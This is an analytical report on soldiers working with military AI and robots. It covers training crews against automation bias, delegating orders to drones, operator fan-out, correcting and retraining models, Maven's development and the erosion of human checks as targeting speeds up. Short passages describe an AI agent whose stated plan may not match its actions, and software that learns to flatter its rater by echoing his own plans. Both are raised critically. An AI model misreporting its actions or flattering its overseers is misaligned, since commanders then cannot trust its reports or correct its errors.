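An organisation's loss of trust can last much longer than a soldier's. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which controls Patriot's operations, took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this in effect removed Patriot from the war, since an incoming missile often leaves no time to ask permission. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote, 14 years later. The Army had changed its training and procedures by then, but the errors he reports from later tests gave the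 Air Force some reason to keep the restrictions.

### An exercise for a battalion

The following illustrative exercise assumes a battalion with 12 crews that use the flagging software, and instructors who know the right answer for every vehicle.

1. Each crew identifies 50 vehicles in recorded video without the software, then another 50 with it.
2. Instructors explain how the software recognises vehicles, where it tends to fail and what its confidence figures mean. Crews look at new scenes and predict whether it will get them right.
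3. In a field exercise, crews use the software for several hours while also handling radios and drones. Instructors plant ten errors for each crew, half of them wrong flags and half missed vehicles, including some of a kind that nobody has mentioned.
4. Six crews, chosen by lot, must report one detail from the raw video before they approve a strike. The other six work as usual.
5. Instructors debrief every soldier from the software's logs, counting separately the correct and the wrong flags that he or she accepted.
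6. A week later, after the developer has fixed one fault, crews watch the software pass the test it failed. They then repeat the field exercise with new errors.

Experiments support some of these steps better than others. The first step has the most direct support, because manual practice has been found to help people catch failures. In the second, the review that linked missing confidence information to automation bias supports teaching the figures, and the rest follows Hawley's advice. In the third, experiments support keeping crews busy, because people with several jobs miss failures they would otherwise catch, but the argument for planting errors is based on Hawley's experience. The fifth and sixth steps are reasonable inferences from the Vincennes recordings and from how trust recovers.

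The fourth step is a small experiment that can give the battalion only limited evidence. A crew that catches seven of its ten planted errors might have a true detection rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%, so ten errors are too few to judge a single crew. Six crews together face 60 errors, which is enough to detect a large benefit from the compulsory check but not a modest one.

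## How leaders pass intent to machines, and how many they can direct

Soldiers who have learned a machine's faults in training still have to tell it what to do in each operation. Suppose the captain wants warning of enemy reinforcements and has three drones to spare. He would tell a lieutenant, "Screen the river crossing until dusk and avoid the village." The lieutenant knows that screening means watching an approach and giving early warning of the enemy, knows which crossing the captain means, and can ask about anything unclear. The captain can give a machine the same order in at least five forms.

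| Method | What the machine receives |
|---|---|
| Direct control | A stream of commands to turn, climb and point the camera |
| Waypoints | Coordinates, heights, a time at each point and a time to fly home |
| Named play | "Screen", the crossing, three drones, until 20:40 |
| Goal with constraints | Report every vehicle that crosses before 20:40, and stay 500 metres from the village |
| Plain language | The captain's own sentence |

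### What each form of the order can lose

Under direct control, a soldier flies each drone by hand. Only the soldier can misread the intent, because the soldier never passes it to the drone. Flying one drone takes nearly all of a soldier's attention, and if the link drops, the drone has no orders to follow.

With waypoints, the captain's staff have to turn dusk into a clock time and the crossing into coordinates, and decide where the cameras point. They can convey "avoid the village" only by drawing the route around it. The instructions don't mark the village as off limits, so a drone that leaves its route to get around an obstacle could fly over it. The vehicle that CBS News saw in Morocco chose its own path to a destination, so anyone sending it past the village would also have to tell it where not to go.

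Naming a play shortens an order because the operator has learned what the play involves and the software is already programmed with it. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes this playbook approach, which he developed with Parasuraman and others and based on a sports team's rehearsed plays. In one prototype, an operator planning a mission for uncrewed combat aircraft could choose "Airfield Denial". The software already had a model of that mission, with phases for flying in, attacking and leaving. The operator had to add a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous, and could specify further details or leave them to the software. They could produce a workable plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections.

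A "screen" play would save the captain similar effort if he and its programmers mean the same thing by screening. Their version might put a drone on each bank, one of them above the village, or send drones after any vehicle that crosses. Miller's prototype would also have had trouble with the second half of his order, because it accepted tasks and required features of a plan but not yet things to avoid.

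Miller lists five ways to delegate: setting a goal, giving a plan, forbidding certain actions or states, requiring others, and stating priorities. An order that gives a goal and constraints lets the drones move if fog covers one bank, whereas fixed waypoints would not. But the captain has to say how close to the village is too close, and whether the limit applies to the drones, their cameras or both. He also has to say what the drones should do if the goal and the limit conflict.

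Miller's fifth method, which he calls policy, settles such conflicts with numbers. Suppose the staff set a penalty of 10 for an unreported vehicle and 4 for each minute a drone spends over the village. A truck crosses under trees, and only a drone flying over the village for two minutes could see it. Software that minimizes the total penalty will send the drone, because two minutes over the village add 8 and missing the truck adds 10. That is right if the captain meant that drones should avoid the village where possible, but wrong if he meant that they must never go there. Staff should enter an absolute prohibition as a limit, not as a penalty.

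Operators can also set a goal by drawing it. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes a system built for OFFSET, a series of swarm trials run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The operator marks on a touchscreen where the robots should concentrate, and they spread out to match. The captain would shade both riverbanks and leave the village blank. According to *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020), each robot moves so that the swarm's time in each area better matches the drawing. A drone that crosses a blank area for a few seconds hardly affects the match, so leaving the village blank would probably stop drones from lingering there but might not keep them out.

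An AI agent can take the captain's sentence as it stands, but then has to interpret it. "Dusk" could mean sunset or the end of twilight, perhaps half an hour later. "Avoid" could forbid entering the village, flying over it or filming it. The agent might also take "screen" to include slowing the enemy down. The other methods require somebody to fill in at least some of these details, but an agent can settle them without reporting that there was a choice.

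CBS News reported that people using Maven in Morocco could ask questions about battlefield data in plain English. An officer may notice that the software has misinterpreted a question before acting on the answer, but if an agent misinterprets an order, the drones may move before anyone notices.

Leaders can combine these methods. In *Designing by Degree*, experts compared three ways of delegating to an uncrewed naval vessel and judged that using different levels of automation at different stages of a decision was more realistic than delegating only tasks or only goals. The captain might give the drones a goal for watching the river and a fixed route near the village, then have a soldier take manual control if a vehicle needs a closer look.

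### Having the machine state its plan back

A leader can catch many misreadings before take-off by having the machine show its plan. In Miller's design, the operator hands over a partly specified mission, and planning software either fills in the rest or reports that it cannot, for example because the targets are beyond the aircraft's fuel range. The operator can then look at a timeline of what each aircraft will do.

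For the river crossing, a useful reply would include a map of the three routes with times and a list of the software's assumptions. It might show that nobody will be watching the crossing for ten minutes while one drone relieves another, and that the route home passes 80 metres from the village school. The captain would immediately see both problems, which he would miss if the software replied only that it would screen the crossing until dusk and avoid the village.

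The captain should also ask what the drones will do if the link fails, or if an enemy truck drives into the village. The answers show how the machine has interpreted the purpose and limits of the order, which a map of the expected route may not show. The software should draw that map from the commands it is about to send, because an agent's description of its plan may not match what it does.

Checking plans has the same weakness as checking flags. After 30 good plans, a busy captain will probably only glance at the next one. Miller also wanted the planning software to keep monitoring the mission and report when the plan was no longer likely to succeed. That would catch some problems the captain missed, but not a plan that was on track to achieve the wrong goal.

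### Calculating fan-out

Giving orders and checking plans takes time, which limits how many machines one person can direct. Researchers call this number fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* estimates it from two quantities. Neglect time (N) is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time (I) is how long a person needs to get it working acceptably again. Olsen and Goodrich prefer the term "interaction effort", because thinking about a robot counts as well as giving it commands.

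Suppose each drone needs two minutes of attention and then works alone for six. It takes up two minutes in every eight, or a quarter of its operator's time, so one operator can manage four. In general, each machine takes up I / (N + I) of a person's time, and fan-out is one divided by that fraction:

fan-out = (N + I) / I = N / I + 1

N / I is the number of other machines the operator can attend to while the first one works alone, and the 1 is the first machine. When the drones meet the enemy, each may work alone for only three minutes before needing four minutes of attention. Fan-out is then 3 / 4 + 1, or 1.75, so the operator can manage only one drone.

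Even in quiet conditions, an operator can direct at most four of these drones, because four leave no spare time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite studies in which performance fell significantly when operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Three drones would keep the operator busy 75% of the time, and two would do so 50% of the time. An operator who also has to listen to the radio should probably direct two.

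Neglect time depends partly on trust, because an operator who distrusts a drone will check on it sooner. A longer neglect time is not always better. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot that drives more slowly can go longer without a new instruction but takes longer to arrive. They add that a robot that accepted orders written in formal logic might work alone for a long time, but writing the orders could take more time than it saved. The same could happen with AI agents. If an officer needs ten minutes to brief an agent and check its plan, each agent must work alone for at least 30 minutes for the officer to manage four.

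Interaction time is hard to measure directly, because an operator may be thinking about a drone without touching the controls. Olsen and Goodrich suggest giving an operator more robots than he can use and counting how many are working effectively at any moment. If an operator with eight drones keeps three working on average, fan-out is about three. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood use such measurements to calculate the interaction effort. If each drone can work alone for six minutes, a fan-out of three implies an interaction time of 6 / (3 − 1), or three minutes, even if the operator spends only one of those minutes pressing buttons.

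### Waiting time and the trouble with averages

A machine that needs help may have to wait for it. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time, W, to the time each machine takes up:

fan-out = N / (I + W) + 1

If each drone waits two minutes, fan-out falls from 4 to 2.5 in quiet conditions and from 1.75 to 1.5 in contact with the enemy.

Cummings and Mitchell tested this with 12 people, nine of them officers or officer cadets, who each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. Sometimes a drone waited because the operator was busy with another one, but much more often because the operator had not noticed it needed help. The average wait was 35 seconds in queues and 264 seconds for unnoticed problems. In the busier of two scenarios, including waiting time cut the estimated fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on how the software helped the operator. The cut was smallest for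 the most automated version, which armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

One version of the software highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested ways to avoid them. Operators using it became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected drones already in need of help. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough, but a captain with a planning assistant could easily make the same mistake.

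Averages also hide the periods when an operator is most overloaded. If the captain's drones spend nine-tenths of the day in quiet conditions and the rest in contact, their average neglect time is 5.7 minutes and their average interaction time is 2.2 minutes. That gives a fan-out of about 3.6, so a planner might assign three drones to each operator. But in contact, when the drones matter most, the operator could manage only one.

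The formula also works best when machines need help one at a time. If four drones each needed help a quarter of the time, at unrelated moments, two or more would need it together about 26% of the time. In battle, drones often need help at the same time because one jammer or ambush can affect every drone in the area. If four drones need help at once and the operator spends four minutes on each, the last one waits 12 minutes. *Dynamic Operator Overload* (Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues, 2014) adapts fan-out into a dynamic model for predicting workload, which suits this problem better than a single average.

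Leaders can prepare for such moments by deciding beforehand what each machine will do if nobody responds. A drone over the river could keep circling until its battery runs out, if the captain would rather risk losing the drone than the warning, or fly home early if he would rather protect the drone. He can also have a second soldier take over some of the drones before the company makes contact.

That soldier's workload may then jump. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), 34 online volunteers watched seven-second clips of simulated drone swarms and reported the colour of the drone that disappeared. Accuracy did not clearly change when the swarm grew by two or four drones from one clip to the next, but when it grew by eight or more, accuracy was lower than when the number had stayed the same. After small reductions, volunteers tended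 to report a higher workload than when the swarm had already been that size.

Directing drones involves much more than spotting a missing one, a task software could often do. The experiment still gives some reason to hand machines over early and a few at a time. Hunt and colleagues note that the manageable number varies too widely with the task, the controls and the swarm's behaviour for a universal figure to be practical.

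### One commander and a hundred robots

Cummings and Mitchell reported that in earlier simulations, people had controlled between one and 12 aircraft, or between one and eight ground vehicles. OFFSET aimed for far more. Its trials took place in mock towns on military bases and ended in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, on the Kentucky-Tennessee border. Two teams developed complete swarm systems, and both let one operator control more vehicles by commanding them in groups.

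Grouping drones can increase fan-out. If one order takes two minutes to give and sends 20 drones to search a street for six minutes, an operator who can manage four groups can direct 80 drones. This works only while the drones in a group can share an order, because a drone that gets stuck on a power line needs separate attention.

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. Their commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town, and called up named tactics such as surveying a building. Software could choose suitable vehicles nearby. The team had prepared much of the mission in advance, in phases that the commander started when conditions were right. Adams told Oregon State University that the commander selects a play and makes minor adjustments, as a quarterback does.

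Adams and colleagues used wearable sensors and a computer model to estimate the workload of two commanders every five seconds. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 3.2% were in the overload range, or about half an hour in 17 hours. Workload often crossed the overload threshold, so those minutes probably came in many short spells. The model was developed for simulated supervision of a remotely piloted aircraft, so its threshold may not fit swarm command exactly.

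Both commanders had also helped develop the system, and they used it for three to eight hours in a typical week. The robots recognised enemies, civilians and bombs by reading printed tags, which is much easier than recognising the real thing. During the mission, people changed the drones' batteries, and someone walked through the launch area with a device that revived drones the simulated enemy had knocked out. The trial is good evidence that an expert can direct about 100 robots in a prepared exercise, but an infantry captain with a week's training might manage far fewer.

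The other team, from the defence company Northrop Grumman, reported an even larger number in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023), with one operator controlling 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. But the operator worked alongside people in four other roles. A swarm commander set the objectives and left the operator to direct the robots. An engineer monitored the network and dealt with faults in individual robots, an operations officer handled logistics and safety, and a field crew recovered vehicles and prepared them to go out again.

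Taranta and colleagues arrived at this division over several trials, partly because each role was about as much as one person could handle. They expect to need fewer field crew as the technology matures. Until then, the ratio of 174 to one includes only the person who gives the robots their orders, and an army that used it to staff a swarm would assign far too few soldiers.

### Robot units in 2025 and 2026

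More recent accounts of units in the field describe far fewer machines per person. Young and Winstead's robot platoon had 18 soldiers for ten machines, and each gun vehicle required two soldiers. The fan-out formula cannot produce a ratio below one machine per person, because it assumes that one person can always run at least one machine.

At the 2026 exercise in Morocco, First Lieutenant Vincent Gasparri, who leads an innovation team in the 173rd Airborne Brigade, gave CBS News a much more favourable figure. He estimated that two robots had replaced about 40 people in one exercise. He was discussing how robots could protect soldiers during breaching operations, so the figure probably describes how many people stayed out of danger rather than how many fewer the unit needed. The robots still needed operators and maintenance, and dozens of people in a distant operations centre were coordinating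 movements on the ground.

Ukrainian units probably also have few machines per person, since most of their ground robots have little autonomy and a remotely operated robot occupies at least one person while it moves. This is an inference, not a count. A Ukrainian developer said that ten drones attacked after losing their link, but if that is true, nobody was directing them by then, so they are not evidence of a higher ratio.

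The captain might therefore plan on one dedicated operator for the three drones at the river while the area is quiet, with two more soldiers ready to take a drone each if the enemy appears. Those two will have other work until then, so he has to decide beforehand which of their jobs can stop.

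## How leaders correct and train the machines they command

Soldiers who work with the same machines for weeks will find mistakes that a clearer order cannot fix. Suppose the captain's flagging software keeps marking water trucks as missile launchers. The sergeant at the screen may say that somebody should "train" it, but people use that word for four different changes, some of which would not affect what the software does tomorrow.

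### Four changes that people call training

The captain's staff can change the software's instructions or settings, for example so that it marks a launcher only when its confidence is above 90%. An order for one operation is also an instruction, but it applies only until the operation ends. The staff can also add memory or reference material, such as a list of local water trucks for a planning assistant. The sergeant can correct each wrong label, and developers can later change the model itself by training it on those corrections.

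| Change | Who can usually make it | When it takes effect | How long it lasts | What to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions or settings | A user, or the soldier who sets up the tool | With the next output | Until someone resets it or the session ends | Familiar cases, including some it should not affect |
| Memory or reference material | Staff who manage the unit's files | When the software next consults it | Until someone removes it, even if it is out of date | Questions with known answers |
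| Corrections for developers | Any operator who checks outputs | Only after developers retrain the model | As long as developers keep training on them | A second person's check of a sample |
| The model itself | Developers, or a technical team with access to it | On installation, often weeks or months later | Until the next version | The full set of tests again |

Ordinary users of the Maven Smart System can already make some of these changes. According to CSIS, one tool lets them work with documents they upload, another provides assistants that have an organisation's own information, and a third lets people build and test functions without writing code. Users can also confirm or reject the labels that Maven's AI puts on objects. Retraining a model takes specialists, and an infantry company has none. The Army has some in its reserves. *75th USARIC AI Team partners with XVIII Airborne Corps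 during Code-a-Thon 24* (Chlosta, 2024) describes a reserve AI team that spent two weeks on an exercise supporting the corps' AI projects.

Soldiers can easily mistake correcting a machine's output for retraining its model. A sergeant who corrects 30 labels in a morning may expect better labels that afternoon, even though the model hasn't changed. A language-model assistant is more confusing, because it may get the next answer right while the correction is still in the conversation, then repeat the mistake in a new session.

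### Learning from demonstrations and from ratings

A machine can learn a task by copying people who demonstrate it. For example, a soldier might fly a drone along a riverbank many times while software records the camera images and the soldier's steering. Developers then train a model to predict the steering from the images. The method needs someone who can do the task well, and a machine that only imitates will usually do no better than the person it copied. Small errors can also take the machine into situations the soldier never demonstrated.

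Rating is easier than demonstrating, since many people can tell good flying from bad without being able to fly. The Army Research Laboratory helped develop an early way to use such ratings, which Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, tested on the Atari game Bowling. It works in a loop:

1. The program plays while a person watches and marks its behaviour as good or bad.
2. The program links each mark to what it did between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier, because people take time to react.
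3. It adjusts a neural network to predict the person's marks more accurately.
4. It chooses whichever action the network predicts the person will rate highest, and the loop repeats.

Nine people each trained a program to play a bowling game for 15 minutes, giving roughly 1,000 ratings. All nine programs came to play at least as well as their trainers, and six played better. The trainers could teach a game they played badly because they could see how many pins fell, and they tended to wait for that before giving a rating. A captain who rates a plan of attack has to wait hours to see the result, and by then many other decisions have affected it.

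The laboratory and Duke University later tried a harder version with 50 untrained adults. In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) had them rate a program continuously by moving a mouse up and down a scale. The program learned from the sum of these ratings and the points it earned in the game. After ten minutes of feedback, its success rate in two maze games was up to 30% higher than that of a program that learned from points alone. In a bowling game, the ratings made little difference.

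Meanwhile, a second network learned to imitate each person's ratings and kept supplying them after the person had left. This saves a great deal of human time, but a trainer's misjudgements can then continue to shape the machine when nobody is there to reconsider them.

### Taking over as a way of teaching

In much of the newer research, people correct a robot while it works, which combines features of both methods. The robot does most of the task, and a person takes over where it is failing. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025), a survey, describes this as a shift from complete demonstrations to help in the situations where robots fail most. *Training in Deployment* (2026) describes a robot that keeps learning after it starts work. The system records whether a person or the machine chose each action, which would also help an army trace a bad habit to its source.

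In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026), the operator sees the robot's planned movement overlaid on the real scene and can take over before the robot moves. The robot then learns from the rejected plan paired with what the operator did instead. This is safer than waiting for the robot to make a mistake, but nobody finds out whether the rejected plan would have worked, so an overcautious operator could teach the robot to avoid things it does well.

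Takeovers are also less reliable lessons than they seem. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with remote-controlled robots supervised a simulated one on three tasks and tended to step in when it stalled. The researchers compared each correction with what the robot was about to do, and the person's action was better in only 51.8% to 69.9% of cases. These figures are for single actions, so a takeover could still have rescued the task overall. The results suggest that a robot should treat corrections as hints. *ROVE* (2026) also treats human takeovers of humanoid robots as mixed in quality.

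Some methods also use the takeover itself as a signal. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes one that penalizes the robot when a person steps in, and another that treats takeovers as evidence of how much the person trusts the robot. Both would be wrong about the captain's soldier at the river, who wants a closer look at a vehicle and takes control of a drone that is flying well. A button for "I need it elsewhere" would prevent some of these errors, if soldiers had time to press it.

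The experiments show how such learning works and where it goes wrong. But they used games and robot-handling tasks, mostly with civilians, so they provide little evidence of how well a platoon could teach a combat drone.

### How the XVIII Airborne Corps shaped Maven

Soldiers have already helped improve a military AI system on a large scale. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the U.S. Army's XVIII Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Developers worked in 90-day cycles of building, testing, collecting feedback and releasing a new version. The corps timed the cycles to match its exercises, which started with simple simulations and progressed to live fire at practice targets.

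Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the work for the corps' artillery, set goals for each cycle instead of fixed technical requirements. The programme sometimes gave two companies the same task to see whose approach worked better. Company engineers sat beside the soldiers, taught them to use the system and noted what frustrated them. Another contractor tested the software continuously.

In one case, soldiers noticed that an algorithm was getting worse as the weather changed, and the developers improved it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. Well-calibrated trust should look like this, although Probasco gives no figures for how far accuracy fell or how often operators noticed.

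Soldiers mostly reported faults and said what they needed, while companies changed the software. At least 21 companies took part, and some people Probasco interviewed put the number as high as 70. If a battalion receives the finished product without engineers or a 90-day cycle, its corrections will probably have much less effect.

The exercises changed how the staff worked as well as the software. *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, an account of the corps' detection algorithms, explains that exercises let the corps refine its daily routines around what the algorithms found. C4ISRNET reported that after years of adjustments the corps could pass on a target in under a minute. Nobody has determined how much of that gain came from better algorithms and how much from practice. AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey* reports that the corps' deputy commander gave Maven a grade of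 "C".

### Where the figure of 20 against 2,000 comes from

CSIS cites a staffing comparison from Probasco's study, which sets the corps' roughly 20 people against the more than 2,000 in the 2003 targeting cell. The study gives no source for the comparison and does not define the "performance" that the smaller cell supposedly matched. Probasco's team relied on interviews, one development exercise it watched in June 2023, and data the corps shared under a formal agreement, so the figure may well be the corps' own estimate.

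Even if both numbers are right, the cells were doing different work, since one was practising while the other was fighting a war. The figure of 20 presumably excludes the companies' engineers, and the comparison does not show whether the smaller cell chose its targets as accurately as the larger one.

Tech Brew later wrote that AI had apparently cut the work of 2,000 analysts to about 20 people in the 2026 war in Iran, but that figure came from earlier exercises. According to Hvylya, which cites The Economist, O'Callaghan made the more modest claim that Maven let staff plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq War with a tenth of the manpower. Planning a war is a different task from running a targeting cell, but a tenth of 2,000 analysts would still be 200 people, not 20. An army should not cut its targeting staff based on either claim.

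### The proposal to record leaders' decisions

Exercises could also teach machines how leaders think. In March 2025, Jensen and Kwon proposed in the War on the Rocks article *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* that the Army capture data on leaders' decisions during training and education and use it to refine its algorithms. Kwon was then a major general responsible for strategic operations at Army headquarters, but the article gives both men's personal views.

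Jensen and Kwon start from how officers come to understand each other. Map exercises, wargames and visits to old battlefields give officers shared examples, so a few words can convey a whole idea. They propose a "living inventory" of these examples in a form that machines can use too. A soldier could then give a drone swarm an objective, its purpose and some limits, and the software could estimate the chance of success. Jensen and Kwon also want soldiers to be able to have algorithms reprogrammed near the front as the enemy adapts.

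If the inventory held 50 examples of what the captain's battalion means by "screen", software would be more likely to interpret the word correctly. Learning which decisions are good is much harder, because a record of leaders' decisions does not show what they should have done.

Suppose the Army records 200 attacks in exercises. Leaders went round the flank in 150 and succeeded in 90 of them (60%). They attacked head-on in the other 50 and succeeded in 40 (80%). Software that copies leaders would recommend the flank because they chose it most often, while software that learns from results would recommend attacking head-on because it succeeded more often. But attacking head-on could be the worse choice, because leaders may have done so only when the enemy was weak. To learn which attack works better in a given situation, developers would need to know what each leader saw, which options they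 considered and why they rejected the others.

The exercise itself will also shape the records. Jensen and Kwon contrast mission command with teaching that rewards the answer a school prefers. If officers give such answers to please an instructor, the software will learn the instructor's preferences. Officers who know the Army is recording every decision may also take fewer risks, particularly if the records could affect their promotion. The Army could reduce this problem by keeping names out of the training data and barring promotion boards from using it.

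### Learning a commander's errors, or his approval

A machine that learns from one person can pick up that person's mistakes. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) reanalysed the ratings from the 50 people in the Duke experiment and found that the same person often rated nearly identical behaviour very differently at different times. Ji and Chen suspect that people reward a program for exploring at first and later expect results. Tiredness and lapses of attention probably add to the inconsistency.

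Ji and Chen first had the program compare only behaviour that a person had rated within the same five seconds. This worked better than the original method for the 15 people who had scored highest on cognitive tests, but slightly worse in one of the maze games when all 50 people were included. They got the best results by building a separate model of each person's judgement and having the 50 models vote on which of two behaviours was better. In both maze games, programs trained this way beat programs that learned from a scoring system written by experts.

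An army could do something similar by collecting ratings from several crews instead of one captain. Voting removes errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that everybody shares. If the same instructors taught all the sergeants in a battalion to treat every long vehicle as a launcher, 50 of them would outvote the one who knows that some are water trucks.

Feedback can also train a machine to agree with its trainer. Deep TAMER's program chose the action it predicted its trainer would rate highest, which worked because the trainers judged it by the pins it knocked down. But if a captain rates a software assistant's plans as soon as it produces them, and gives higher marks to those that resemble his own, the software will learn to offer him his own ideas. His ratings will rise, and he may conclude that the software is improving. A staff might make the same mistake with Pfaff's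 score for "cognitive resonance".

The captain can make this less likely by writing down his own plan before he sees the assistant's, and by rating plans again after the exercise, when the umpires have shown what the enemy was doing. Staff can also slip in a few seriously flawed plans and check whether he rates them low.

### When neighbouring units' systems diverge

Corrections that work well within one unit can cause confusion between units. Suppose the captain sets his software to mark launchers only above 90% confidence, while the next company leaves its threshold at 60%. A truck that the model scores at 75% drives from the captain's area into the next company's. It is unmarked on the captain's map, then appears as a launcher on his neighbour's. The division's staff might think that a launcher has just arrived.

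Pooling corrections would keep the systems alike. *Value as Memory* (2026) describes recent systems that combine human corrections from several robots and tasks. Probasco recommends a library of vetted software, so that a solution from one unit is available to others that use it for essentially the same purpose. That condition matters because a correction that helps in open desert may do harm in a forest. In the maze games, Ji and Chen found that training one model on everyone's ratings worked less well than letting separate models vote, because people had given similar behaviour conflicting ratings.

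A division could keep one tested model for everyone, let companies change a short list of settings, and show those settings beside any report a company passes on. A company that found a fault in the model would report it to the division instead of fixing its own copy, but the fix would then take longer to reach the soldiers who need it.

### Retesting after a change

An update can improve a model on average and still make it worse at the task that matters most. Suppose the old software correctly labels 95% of vehicles of every type. In a test on 1,000 vehicles, including 100 water trucks, it makes 50 errors, five of them on water trucks. The new version correctly labels 99% of the other vehicles but only 75% of the water trucks. It makes 34 errors in the same test, but 25 of them are on water trucks.

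Testers should therefore run both versions on the same cases and look at each one that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. A handful of cases is not enough, just as it is not enough when qualifying an agent. If an update spoils 5% of the labels that used to be correct, a check of 20 such cases picked at random will miss it about 36% of the time. Testers also need cases that developers have not used for training, because a model that now recognises the 30 trucks the sergeant corrected may only have memorised those 30 pictures.

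Soldiers also need to update their trust when the system changes. A crew that has spent a month learning to double-check trucks at dusk will keep doing so after the developers fix that fault, and may not double-check the tarpaulins that the new version misidentifies. The crew needs a short note on what has improved and what has got worse, followed by practice on examples of both.

Sometimes the whole model is replaced while the interface stays the same. CSIS reports that Palantir says its software can work with many companies' language models. After the order to remove Claude, the Pentagon's research chief said the department would never again depend on one model. Having several vendors protects a unit from losing its assistant in a contract dispute. But instructions and documents the unit prepared for one model may produce different results with another, so a replacement needs the full set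 of tests even if the interface hasn't changed.

### What a new commander inherits

Captains change jobs often, and a new one takes over both a system that the unit has adapted and soldiers who have adapted to it. Diedrich, Riccio and colleagues (2023) argue in *Toward a Theory of Human-AI Co-Learning and Trustworthiness* that people and AI shape each other through shared experience, for better or worse, whether or not anyone intends it. They recommend judging both by their observable behavior. Their work is theoretical and draws heavily on Army research into soldiers' values, but it describes a real difficulty for the new captain. If nobody reacts when the software marks a launcher beside the well, the crew may be careless, or they may have learned that the software always mistakes the water truck for a launcher.

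The outgoing captain should leave a written record that covers:

- the model's version, when it last changed, and who can restore the previous one
- the standing instructions and settings, with the reason for each
- the reference files in use, and when each goes out of date
- whose corrections developers have already trained on, and which are still waiting
- the latest test results for each set of conditions, and anything that has changed since
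- known faults, and what soldiers do about them, including any functions they have switched off

The new captain can then check the record by running the unit's version and the standard one on the same 200 recorded vehicles. If the two disagree on 12 and the unit's version is right about nine of those, the local changes have helped on balance but introduced three errors. Somebody should still check a sample of the 188 where they agree, because both versions may have the same fault. If the outgoing captain has left no record and nobody can explain the settings, the safest course is to go back to the standard version and restore the local changes one at a time, testing each.

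## Whether speed and reliance weaken a leader's judgement

A captain who inherits an AI system can catch its mistakes only if he has time to review its output and knows enough to recognise a bad recommendation. AI could leave him too little time today if it works faster than people can check it. If it also does the work from which officers used to learn, a captain ten years from now may have plenty of time and still not recognise a mistake. More staff would help with the lack of time but not with the lack of knowledge.

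### Recommendations per hour and minutes per check

Suppose an officer needs four minutes to check a recommended target properly, by watching the video, finding a recent image and seeing what else is nearby, so he can check 15 an hour. A staff working by hand sends him 10 an hour, and he keeps up. New software then sends him 60 an hour, which leaves one minute for each. He must hold most of them back, glance at all of them, or approve some without looking.

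The table shows what happens over ten hours if 5% of the recommendations are wrong, a proper check catches 90% of the wrong ones, and a one-minute look catches 40%. All these figures are invented.

| How the unit handles the targets | Targets decided | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|
| Staff work by hand, and the officer checks all ten an hour | 100 | 0.5 |
| Software sends 60 an hour, and the officer checks 15 and holds the rest | 150 | 0.75 |
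| Software sends 60 an hour, and the officer glances at all of them | 600 | 18 |
| Software sends 60 an hour, and the officer checks 15 and approves 45 unseen | 600 | 23 |
| Software sends 60 an hour, and four officers check all of them | 600 | 3 |

A person approves every strike in all five cases, so a rule that requires human approval would treat them as equally safe. Witnesses made a similar point to Congress on 16 September 2026, warning that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, because AI's growing role in recommending targets leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They were giving opinions, not measurements, but checkers do have less time for each recommendation if recommendations increase and the number of checkers does not.

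In the last row, four officers who check everything properly still approve six times as many wrong targets as the unit that works by hand, because their speed lets them decide on six times as many targets. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the extra strikes achieve.

Less accurate software needs more checking. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. The software has probably improved since then, but at 60% accuracy an officer would have to correct about 40 of every 100 labels, and a one-minute look would not be nearly enough.

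### Three minutes in Morocco

Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero told CBS News that a decision made in three minutes at African Lion, the American-led exercise in Morocco in 2026, might have taken "two or three hours" five years earlier. Staff in an operations centre hundreds of miles away used Palantir's software, and a person approved the target before ordering an artillery unit to strike.

This is one officer's estimate for one decision in a drill, but it is still informative. If the whole process took three minutes, nobody can have spent longer than that on checking, unless they did some of it beforehand. The figure does not show whether the decision was as good as the slower one would have been.

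The effect on judgement also depends on which work disappeared. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a Palantir video that staff used to work in eight or nine systems and move detections between them by hand, KTVZ reported. Removing that work takes almost no judgement away from a commander, though a clerk who handled each detection may occasionally have noticed something odd. If the two or three hours were mostly copying and waiting, the officer who approves the target could have as much time to think as before.

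In some fights, the side that decides faster survives. A captain who has found a mortar that is about to move cannot wait two hours to decide. But a target that has stood in the same place for ten years will still be there tomorrow, so a captain needs some reason other than the risk of losing it to decide in three minutes.

### Maven in the war with Iran

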